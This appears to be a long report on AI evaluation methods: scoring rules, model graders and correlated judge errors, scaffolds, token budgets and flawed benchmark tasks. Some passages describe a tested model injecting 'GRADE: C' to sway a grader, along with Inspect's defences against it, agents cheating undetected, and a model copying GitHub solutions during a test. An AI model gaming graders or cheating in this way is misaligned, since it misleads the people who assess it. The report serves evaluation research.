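A scorer for a multiple-choice test has to find one letter in a reply that may be several paragraphs long. *Safety Under Scaffolding* shows how much can depend on this step. David Gringras of Harvard University, the paper's author, who found the stray "I" described earlier, tested whether a model's safety scores still hold when the model works inside a scaffold. Gringras gave six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. One let the model reason and use simple tools, another had a second copy of the model criticise the answer, and the third, map-reduce, split the question into parts, had the model answer each part separately and combined the results.

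The questions came from four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether models refuse the right requests. Gringras registered the hypotheses and main analysis in advance and analysed 60,112 responses. Code extracted the answer from about 81% of them, and a model judged the rest. The map-reduce scaffold lowered the average safety score by 7.3 percentage points, and the other two scaffolds each lowered it by less than one point.

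In a smaller side test of ready-made agent frameworks, the scorer could fall back on a pattern that accepted any capital letter standing alone. That worked for CrewAI, which typically replied with a single letter, but not for OpenAI's Agents SDK. The SDK's replies averaged 765 characters and could begin with phrases like "I can determine that", so the "I" could be scored as the answer.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* reports that this pattern caused errors of 32 to 41 percentage points on a set of factual questions about AI, enough to distort the ranking of the frameworks. CrewAI appeared to be 48 points ahead of the Agents SDK. When Gringras limited the pattern to the letters A to E, the gap shrank to 15 points, and the remaining gap came from how the replies were formatted.

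The choice between two sound scoring rules can also change a model's score considerably. Many replies mention several options before settling on one, so a scorer can take either the first marked answer or the last. Gringras took the last, which raised Llama 4's accuracy on the bias benchmark from 76.7% to 93.0% because the model tended to reason at length before it answered. The other models' scores hardly changed. Safety institutes have also disagreed about how to extract answers to GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

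Some replies contain no readable answer under any rule. Gringras calculated the results for the three multiple-choice benchmarks twice, once counting such replies as unsafe and once leaving them out. With map-reduce, 5.7% of the replies from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were unreadable, and its safety score was 69.8% when they counted as unsafe and 74.0% when they were left out. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the scaffold with simple tools lowered the safety score by 1.6 points if unreadable replies counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if they were left out. Inspect's default corresponds to counting unreadable replies as unsafe.

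Detecting refusals is harder than finding a letter. An earlier version of the study searched for keywords typical of a refusal. Gringras later replaced the keywords with a model as judge, and the two methods agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, 39.3% of the smaller requests inside the scaffolds appeared to leak harmful information when scored by keywords, compared with 4.4% when scored by the judge. Testers who want to leave refusals out of a capability score therefore need a reliable way to recognise them.

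Scoring rules can also change which model ranks first. Gringras gave five models 70 of the sycophancy questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored highest on the multiple-choice version, with 57.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the open-ended version, with 75.0%. Code scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones, so the difference may come partly from the scoring and partly from how the models behaved.

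These figures are limited evidence about Inspect. Gringras used separate code, built largely with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the study, and did not test dangerous capabilities. But Inspect's scorers also have to turn free text into verdicts, and some of their rules are just as easy to overlook. According to the UK AI Security Institute's reference page, the mathematics scorer has a time limit for interpreting an answer. If interpretation takes longer, the answer counts as wrong. Because the limit is in real time, the result can depend on how busy the computer is.

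### When a model does the grading

When Inspect uses a model to grade an open answer, it fills in a template with the question, the tested model's answer, the criterion for a correct answer and grading instructions, according to UK AISI's *Model Grading*. The grading model reasons about the answer and ends its reply with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect, and Inspect uses a text pattern to extract the grade. Organisations that keep the defaults use the same prompt and pattern, and may well choose the same grading model too.

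By default, the grader must mark a half-right answer as either right or wrong, though testers can allow partial credit. The default settings also give it the original question and the final answer but not the conversation between them, so it could miss that an agent had cheated. The grader runs with the model provider's usual settings, which often include some randomness, so a borderline answer can get a different grade if it is graded again.

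By default, the tested model grades its own answers, so two models tested on the same task can have different graders. A model that grades leniently can gain an advantage over a stricter one, even though the scoring code is identical. A task author can prevent this by making Inspect raise an error when no grader has been chosen.

Sharing the grader's code also gives teams protections they would otherwise have to build themselves. A tested model could try to influence its grade by writing "GRADE: C" in its answer. Inspect takes the last grade in the grader's reply, so a grade that the grader quotes earlier does not count. The default templates also mark the beginning and end of the answer with a random code, which Inspect creates after the model has finished writing. The model can't know the code, so it can't convincingly fake the end of its answer and add new instructions. Any model tested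 with these defences could try to exploit a weakness in them.

Using several graders can reduce the effect of one grader's mistakes. Inspect supports panels, which assign a grade only if more than half of the graders give it. If one of three graders replies "correct", another replies "incorrect" and the third gives an unreadable reply, the sample stays unscored. Panels help much only if their members make different mistakes, and two recent studies found that they often make the same ones.

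*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the most common label. In a sample of 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong on the same 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

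Kohli expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes, which is how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A panel of k judges has k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) effective votes, where r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, nine judges have nine effective votes, and if it is 1, they have one. Kohli measured an r of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. On a second dataset, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 points. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

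The overlap also exists among newer and more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. For example, two independent judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 0.6% of pairs. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 5%.

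Choosing graders from different companies did not reduce shared errors. Across six leading models, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's three models. The correlation between leading models and small open models was only 0.07, and adding five small models to the six leading ones doubled the panel's effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok on their own (93.3%), because the small models made more mistakes.

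Neither study had models grade benchmark answers against a reference answer, which is often easier. Graders are less likely to make the same misjudgements when checking whether a paragraph agrees with the reference answer "pantry" than when deciding which of two essays is better. The risk of shared misjudgements is probably greatest for behaviour such as deception or sycophancy, where the grader often has only a general description of what to look for. A developer and an institute could then misjudge many of the same transcripts even if they used different harnesses and graders from different companies.

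Agreement between graders is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the main judge, a Gemini model, agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 94.7% of the responses that Gringras compared. This rules out many random mistakes, but it can't reveal errors that both models make. For judges that compare systems, UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, the guide for Inspect Evals contributors, recommends checking them against 50 to 100 labels from people or a stronger model. Human labels seem safer, given how much leading models' errors overlap.

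### Whether a published rule is enough

Every harness needs a rule for handling refusals, crashes and unreadable replies, and Inspect's defenders can reasonably say that one published rule is better than many private ones. If one institute excluded refusals and another counted them as failures, they could report 57% and 40% for the same model and spend weeks looking for the cause. A common published rule prevents this and lets anyone look up how a score was calculated.

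The rule is also only a default, and a tester can replace the scorer, the metrics, the grading prompt, the grading model and the way Inspect combines repeated attempts. Under the Inspect Evals guide, contributors should keep these parts replaceable, so a tester can usually change the scoring of a public benchmark without rewriting it. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, testers can run the model first and score the saved log in a separate step, so they can often change the rule later without the time and expense of generating the answers again. An institute that disagreed with a developer about how to score refusals could therefore calculate both percentages from one log.

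These are good reasons to keep a common default, but a uniform rule makes scores comparable only if the models fail in similar ways. A second model that was as able as the one in the invented example but never refused would solve 57 of the 100 tasks and score 17 points higher under the default rule. Although the rule treats both models alike, the gap would reflect their willingness to help rather than their ability. Testers can override the default, but they won't know to do so if they haven't noticed the refusals, and the averaged score gives them little reason to look.

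Testers could avoid most of this by publishing how many tasks the model solved, failed and refused, and how many the scorer left out. Readers could then calculate the percentage that suits their question. For a dangerous capability, these counts are not enough, because no scoring method can show whether the model would have solved a task it refused. To find out, the tester has to run the task again with a different prompt or with the model's safeguards switched off.

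## How default agents and token budgets limit measured capability

A capable model may fail a task because it refuses, runs out of tokens, loses track of what it has tried, or lacks a tool that would have made the job easy. Elicitation is the evaluators' term for trying to bring out a model's full ability. It includes writing good prompts, choosing a scaffold and setting the token budget. The token budget is the amount of text the model may read and write before the run stops.

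Poor elicitation usually lowers scores. A weak scaffold or a small token budget can stop a model from breaking into a test server that it could otherwise have broken into, but is unlikely to make it succeed at a break-in beyond its ability. If a score was still rising with the budget when the test ended, it is therefore only a lower bound on the model's capability, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026).

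Because these errors lower scores, averaging several testers' results doesn't remove them. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks. A developer and an institute test it with the same default scaffold and budget, and both get 45%. Another tester gives the model more tokens and gets 55%. The average is about 48%, but the model can evidently solve at least 55%. Readers who didn't know the budgets differed might well trust the two matching results and dismiss the higher one.

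Exceptions occur mostly when a generous set-up lets a model succeed without the ability the tester wants to measure. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier model that had internet access during a test of software repairs. The model copied existing solutions from GitHub for 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of these once the testers blocked the site.

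Extra attempts can also overstate a model's capability. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit many answers in one run and counted the run as a success if any answer was right. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, success rates in runs without feedback fell on most benchmarks. A user who can't tell which answer is right would get less from the model than the higher figure suggests.

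### How four scaffolds work

Inspect's react() agent uses a loop called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". A model repairing a program that fails one of its tests might run the failing test, open a file, change a line, run the test again and submit. The loop does not require the model to plan ahead or compare alternatives, although the model may do so in its own reasoning.

Triframe, a scaffold developed by METR, adds several steps before each action. First, a call to the model as an advisor suggests a strategy. Several parallel calls then propose actions, and further calls compare them. For example, one proposal might be to rewrite a function and another to read the test first. Triframe executes only the highest-rated action. This can filter out a rash step, but each action takes many model calls.

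Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is closer to ReAct in that it runs a simple loop, but it has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code also has a simple main loop, from which the model can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both give the model much longer instructions than ReAct or Triframe do, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have optimised these agents for their own models, whereas METR has not tuned ReAct or Triframe to any one company's models.

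### What CAISI and the UK institute use

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April and published the results on 1 May. It ran all the agentic tests with Inspect's built-in ReAct agent. With a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens, the model scored 74% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified. With a budget of 1 million, it scored 32% on a set of difficult hacking challenges and 44% on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting command-line tools in another programming language.

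CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model, gives the formula for weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input is usually far larger than unique input because an agent sends the conversation back to the model at every step. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which 400,000 are unique. Its weighted total is 492,000 tokens (200,000 for output, 92,000 for unique input and 200,000 for total input), just under CAISI's limit for SWE-bench Verified.

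Other testers count tokens differently. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a comparison of coding agents on open-ended problems, counts all input and output tokens, including repeated text. By that count, the same run used 10.2 million tokens. A limit of 500,000 weighted tokens can therefore allow more work than a limit of several million unweighted ones, so readers can't compare two budgets without knowing the unit.

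CAISI noted that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It said this was probably due to differences in the system prompt, scaffold and token budget, but did not measure how much each contributed. To rule out configuration errors, it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science test GPQA-Diamond. This was a sensible check on how CAISI ran the model, but it could not show whether the ReAct agent or its budget lowered the model's scores on programming tasks.

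The common settings were meant to make models comparable, and CAISI's main conclusion was that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. If a plain ReAct loop lowers every model's score by about the same number of points, the estimate of that gap is sound even though the scores are too low. The estimate would be less reliable if the lack of a custom scaffold lowered some models' scores more than others.

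CAISI used the same agent and budgets for GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and repeated its warning about SWE-bench Verified. For ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, it instead tuned the ReAct scaffold to match the benchmark's official version and allowed 300 messages per task. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt from the developer that only specified how to format the explanation, answer and confidence, but scores were 5–10% lower without it.

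The UK institute has deliberately kept a low token limit on its shorter hacking tasks so that it can still compare new models with old ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains that the cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple agent scaffold artificially lower success rates. Without the cap, recent models succeeded so often that the institute could no longer estimate their time horizons.

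In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used the same cap. The institute concluded that its set-up probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had made no special effort to elicit their abilities. But each open model still matched the same closed models when the researchers raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of tasks, so the low cap doesn't seem to have distorted the comparison.

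Longer tasks get much larger budgets. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) set a limit of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

### Published gaps between scaffolds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold (their "harness") often matters more than the model when leading models attempt long tasks. One of their main examples is SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of software repairs, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, a gap of 9.5 points. The six leading models differed by only 4.9 points when they all used the standard scaffold.

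Zhang and colleagues took both figures from a leaderboard by Morph, the company behind a search tool for coding agents. The lower figure comes from Scale Labs, which ran the models in a scaffold called SWE-Agent. The source of the higher figure is unclear. A chart by Quesma (2026) also lists it, but only as a self-reported score.

Other tests of the same model show a smaller gap. Augment Code ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the code editor Cursor and Auggie, the coding agent it sells. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* used Terminus-2, which gives the model little more than a command line, and got almost the same score as the 51.6% Anthropic had reported.

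| Scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro score | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | 45.9% | Scale Labs |
| Claude Code | 49.8% | Augment Code |
| Cursor | 50.2% | Augment Code |
| Terminus-2 | 51.4% | Center for AI Safety |
| Auggie | 51.8% | Augment Code |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | Unclear |

With Augment Code's figure, Claude Code's lead over SWE-Agent shrinks from 9.5 points to 3.9. The two scores for Claude Code are more than five points apart, so something other than the choice of scaffold must have had a large effect, possibly the version, the budget or internet access. Augment Code has a commercial interest in Auggie's lead, but less reason to understate Claude Code relative to SWE-Agent. In Augment Code's test, the bare command line also scored slightly higher than Claude Code, which suggests that elaborate scaffolds don't always add several points.

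Zhang and colleagues also report larger gaps. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent and 34% with a general-purpose scaffold, and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Grok 4 scored 58.6% with SWE-Agent but 72–75% with xAI's own scaffold. A poorly suited scaffold can therefore greatly understate a model's ability. However, many of the comparisons come from different teams, so other settings may also have differed.

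Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on the same 100 programming tasks, twice each. The minimal scaffold did not retry failed tool calls or shorten long conversations. An improved version did both, and a full version also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state after a mistake. Moving from the minimal to the full scaffold raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the scores of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by 8.5 points each. Within each scaffold, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart.

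GPT-5.4 scored highest in the minimal scaffold, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. With 100 tasks, leads of a point or two could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had picked models with similar scores on a public leaderboard, so small differences between them were likely. The gains from better scaffolding are more convincing because all three models improved at each step.

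### METR's comparison

People had often objected that METR's simple scaffolds must underestimate models, given how much work has gone into Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR reported that it had tested this directly by measuring the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and of GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex.

METR used a bootstrap to judge the differences. It repeatedly drew a random sample from the existing results, recalculated both time horizons and recorded which was longer. If two scaffolds are equally good, each should be ahead in about half of the samples. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, practically a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so the evidence leaned towards Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

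The budget was 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the limit, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, which barely changed the time horizon.

Some of the failures suggest why the commercial products did no better. People mostly use these products interactively, but METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. METR also found and rescored correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of extra spaces or line breaks, which would otherwise have counted against the scaffolds.

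The bootstrap percentages show which scaffold was ahead, but not how large a difference the data could have missed. METR's software for running the two products inside Inspect still had some flaws. A version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better in it, though METR doubted it would more than double the time horizon. Newer models have since superseded both of the models tested. METR's earlier, smaller trials of Claude Code and Codex with other models had not shown major improvements either.

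### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the two groups made different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues started from a scaffold without basic error handling and stopped every run after 50 steps. METR started from scaffolds that already worked well. Its preliminary measurements also indicated that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so each commercial product had to beat the stronger of the two scaffolds for that model. An institute that uses ReAct for every model doesn't have the advantage of choosing the stronger scaffold for each one.

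Larger, newer tests suggest that the effect depends heavily on the model. In autumn 2026, Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of their revised SWE-Bench Pro. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but 7.5 for the weaker model Inkling. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. However, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks, which left little room for a better scaffold to help.

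The scaffold had a greater effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, which offers only a command line. The runs had a time limit of 50 minutes but no cap on total tokens, so the extra consumption hardly affected the score. A cap of 2 million tokens per run would probably have produced a much larger gap in scores, in Pi's favour. A scaffold that hardly affects scores in one organisation's tests can therefore lower them in another's if the second organisation sets a tighter token limit.

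Scores also depend on how well the scaffold suits the model. *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of how coding agents handle constraints in real projects, compares two open-source scaffolds, OpenCode and Cline. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline, but Qwen-3.5-Flash scored 14.1 points higher in Cline. GLM-5.1 scored almost the same in both. A tester using only one of these scaffolds would have badly underestimated at least one model.

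Such differences can arise during training. *DCAS* (2026), a study of how to train agents that work across scaffolds, cites an experiment by the developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next in which models trained in the OpenHands scaffold did poorly in SWE-agent, while models trained in SWE-agent did moderately well in OpenHands. *DCAS* also suggests that complex scaffolds matter less as models improve. The Center for AI Safety's results fit this, since the advantage of Codex over a bare command line fell from 25% with GPT-5 to 4% with the later GPT-5.4.

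### What larger budgets reveal

The broadest evidence on token budgets comes from McFadyen and colleagues at the UK institute. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with one ReAct-style scaffold in Inspect. When a conversation exceeded 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older parts with a summary. Without a method like this, a model would fill its context window long before using a budget of several million tokens.

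| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
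| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two mathematics and knowledge tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The gains on software tasks were small, but testers already use large budgets there, and tokens still matter at lower limits. According to AISI's July article, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. Performance may therefore have already levelled off by METR's 8 million tokens, which would explain why 32 million made so little difference.

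Extra tokens help more in hacking tasks than in tests of medical advice, where an agent gets little feedback. An agent attacking a system can usually see whether an attempt worked and try something else. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports experiments by the institute and the security company Irregular in which recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

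The institute found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a human would take, so a low budget also cuts off the longest tasks first. These are often the tasks most relevant to serious risks. At the current frontier, the institute's estimate of the 80% time horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. When the institute described the task suite in May, its longest task took 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is probably an extrapolation.

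Newer models gained more from additional tokens than older ones. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. A fixed token cap can therefore make progress look slower than it is, even though it keeps the test the same from year to year.

### When the default becomes a shared ceiling

Testers who all use the same default settings can all underestimate a model that would do noticeably better with other settings. By July 2026, no model that the UK institute had tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. If a developer and an institute had both stopped at 10 million, they would probably have agreed that the model couldn't complete it.

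A modest default token budget doesn't limit measured capability if the results have already levelled off. Testers can partly check this without new runs. METR used its existing results to calculate the score at each smaller budget, counting every run still unfinished at that point as a failure. If the curve of score against budget is flat well before the limit, more tokens are unlikely to help that agent. If it is still rising, the tester needs to run the agent for longer, as METR did with Claude Code. The UK institute is working on "minimum informative budgets" based on a similar idea. But even if the curve is flat for one scaffold, another scaffold might do better.

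Evaluators are reluctant to go further partly because of cost. The institute's hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost $3,500 for one model. A government institute can afford this, but the cost grows quickly with more models and scaffolds or with tasks that need hundreds of millions of tokens.

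Comparability is another reason to keep a default. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, uses one plain scaffold for every model and avoids commercial products because they change between releases, which makes old scores hard to reproduce. These changes may not always affect scores much. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, reports scores between 87.3% and 88.4% on a version of Terminal-Bench across four versions of Claude Code. DeepSeek also tested the model in other scaffolds, including Codex, OpenCode and its own. Such tests show a developer which scaffold suits its model, which an outside tester can't learn from a single default.

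Organisations tend to replace the default agent when they care more about a model's best performance than about a clean comparison. *Scientist World* (2026), which tests AI systems as researchers, uses a developer's official scaffold where one exists and compares each model and scaffold as a unit. Models without an official scaffold run in Claude Code, so they share a default built for a competitor's models.

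Epoch AI uses a simple loop as its standard agent for SWE-bench Verified and reminds the model after each turn how many tokens it has left. It also reports some results from Claude Code and Codex. Both Epoch AI and METR run these two agents through Inspect SWE, a package that connects them to Inspect. This lets both organisations test whether a different scaffold raises the score, but a fault in the package could make the agents perform worse in both sets of tests.

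## Errors in shared task suites

Changing the harness or the agent does not fix a mistake in the task itself. One task in SWE-Bench Pro, the software-repair benchmark, involves an operator called "is not one of", which should return true when a value is missing from a list. The task's test code supplies the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159 and 4 but expects "false", so an agent that writes the operator correctly fails. The original programmers had made this mistake and later fixed it, but the benchmark kept the uncorrected test, according to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

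*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) sorts errors in shared task suites into types. A reference solution may use the wrong method or the wrong columns of a data file. The scoring code may set the wrong tolerance for a numerical answer, the instructions may contradict the scoring code, or a file path may not exist in the container where the agent works. These errors are all in the task's files, so anyone who copies the task also gets the errors.

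Tasks also spread between organisations more easily than harnesses do. SWE-Bench Pro was written for other tools, but UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), the package page for a September release of Inspect Evals, explains how to run it in Inspect through the Inspect Harbor package. Michael Schmatz of the UK AI Security Institute wrote in 2025 that CAISI had based its version of Cybench on the public one in Inspect Evals. An error in the public version could have reached CAISI even if CAISI had never used Inspect.

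### How a benchmark gets into Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals began as a handful of examples. By May 2026 it had more than 120 benchmarks, which together contained more than 200 Inspect tasks, according to its *About the Register*. Most are ports, which are existing benchmarks rewritten to run in Inspect.

In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), three of the maintainers at the time, describe how this worked. Volunteers joined five-week programmes in which a project manager oversaw five to ten engineers. Before writing code, volunteers had to write a plan covering the benchmark's scope, method and scoring, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed. They then wrote the port and checked each other's work on part of the data. Reviewers also read logs to confirm that a leading model or a person could complete the questions,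 since a broken tool can make a capable model look weak.

Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* later also required a new benchmark to have a report on whether its name, data and scoring were valid, plus an analysis of transcripts from each model tested. Contributors could have an AI agent prepare most of this, but a human maintainer still reviewed the code.

Contributors tested a port mainly by checking whether it gave the same results as the original. They ran leading models on it and investigated any score that differed from the reference by more than 5%. Differences were fairly common, because benchmarks are often published without settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. To save money, contributors often ran only a random subset of the data, using 10–20% of it or spending at most $100.

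Comparing a port's score with a published score is a weak test when the port is run on only a small subset of questions. Suppose a model's published score is 60%, and a contributor runs 100 questions and accepts anything from 55% to 65%. A perfect port would score outside this range about a quarter of the time. A port with a bug that lowers the model's true score to 55% would pass about half the time. Running several models helps, but a bug that affects only a few unusual questions could still go unnoticed.

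Even an exact match with published results shows only that the port is faithful. If the original answer key has ten wrong answers, a faithful port has the same ten, and correcting them would move its scores away from the reference. Porting can still reveal errors when someone reads the old code closely. Abbas and colleagues list buggy reference implementations among the problems they encountered.

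The maintainers acknowledged the risk. Abbas and colleagues warn that a central repository could become a single point of failure and spread its errors across the research community. In September 2025, six staff members of the UK AI Security Institute and two from CAISI gave the maintainers detailed feedback. Users reported problems including crashes, badly configured tools and undetected cheating. Some users did not trust the ports and ran their own checks, which duplicated work but also created another chance to find errors.

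### The register of outside benchmarks

On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new benchmarks. The maintainers had found it hard to keep so many in one package, because benchmarks often needed conflicting versions of other software. They also could not review every submission thoroughly without putting contributors off. Authors now keep their code in their own repositories and submit a short file that adds the benchmark to a public register.

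The file points to a specific revision of the code, so if the author later changes the scoring, users of the register keep getting the old version until somebody updates the entry. Users also install each benchmark separately, so an update to one can't break another.

The maintainers call the checks on these submissions "fairly minimal". According to the Inspect Evals user guide, a program confirms that the file has the right format, the repository is public and the revision exists. For new entries and significant changes, Anthropic's Claude then reads the code to check that the tasks exist and look runnable, that the description is accurate, and that the code does nothing malicious, such as stealing passwords. None of the listed checks compares scores with published results or looks for wrong answers.

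Authors can still follow the old standards, but Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* describes them as "no longer enforced here". The maintainers plan to show users which standards each benchmark meets. For now, the documentation lists benchmarks that passed the full review alongside ones that passed only the lighter checks. This difference will likely matter more over time, because testers need new benchmarks as models master the old ones, and the new ones arrive through the register.

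### Version numbers

Inspect Evals gives each of its tasks a version of the form N-X, such as 3-A. Under its *Task Versioning* rules, the number goes up when a change could affect results, such as a different prompt, dataset or scoring rule. The letter changes when users have to run the task differently, for instance because a setting was renamed. Scores from 3-A and 3-B are therefore comparable, but scores from 3-A and 4-A may not be.

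The UK AI Security Institute illustrates this with MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering through past data-science competitions. On 26 February 2026, the task went from version 3-A to 4-B. The number changed because the time limit for each sample rose to six minutes, and the letter changed because users could now set the memory and processing power.

In the institute's example, which uses made-up scores, a tester runs GPT-4o on version 3 and gets 0.909, then upgrades to version 4, runs GPT-5 and gets 0.955. GPT-5 appears to lead by 4.6 points, but version 4 also gave it more time. The tester can rerun GPT-4o on version 4, where it gets 0.920 and the lead shrinks to 3.5 points, or reinstall version 3 and run GPT-5 there, where it gets 0.940 and leads by 3.1 points. The standard errors are between four and seven points, so even these fair comparisons don't establish that GPT-5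 is better.

Rerunning old models on a new version of a suite can be expensive, and some models are no longer available. Keeping the old version avoids the reruns but also keeps its errors. The worst case for a shared suite is that a developer tests on version 3, an institute tests on version 4, and neither publishes which version it used. If version 4 has a longer time limit, readers could then mistake the effect of the extra time for better elicitation by the institute.

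The versioning system relies on people recognising that a change matters. A contributor who considers a new prompt harmless may leave the task's version number as it is. The number also covers only the task, so a scoring fix in Inspect's core library can change results while the version number stays the same.

### Ports that became different tests

The port of scBench shows how a task can change even when the questions stay the same. scBench tests whether agents can analyse data on gene activity in individual cells. Its developers released 30 of its 394 tasks, and Robert Amanfu ported those to Inspect Evals. In April 2026, Amanfu reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 50% of these tasks in the original set-up but only 30% in Inspect.

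Amanfu attributed the gap mainly to the agent. In the original set-up, the model usually wrote a complete Python script at each step. The port's agent had a separate Python tool that kept nothing in memory between calls, so data loaded in one call was gone in the next. The original also allowed 100 steps, or about 200 messages, while the port stopped after 100 messages. One early difference favoured the port, whose first prompt gave the model a hint by naming the field and listing useful software.

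With only 30 tasks, each score has a standard error of about nine points, so chance may account for part of the 20-point gap. But the gap narrowed when Amanfu ran the original agent inside Inspect, which supports the explanation.

The current port uses that original agent only if the tester has installed an extra package. Otherwise, according to Inspect Evals' *scBench*, it uses an agent built with react(). Two organisations could therefore type the same command and run different agents. The ten-minute time limit also includes downloading the data, which takes about four minutes on average the first time and can take ten. An agent may therefore run out of time on the first run but have plenty on the second, when the files are already downloaded.

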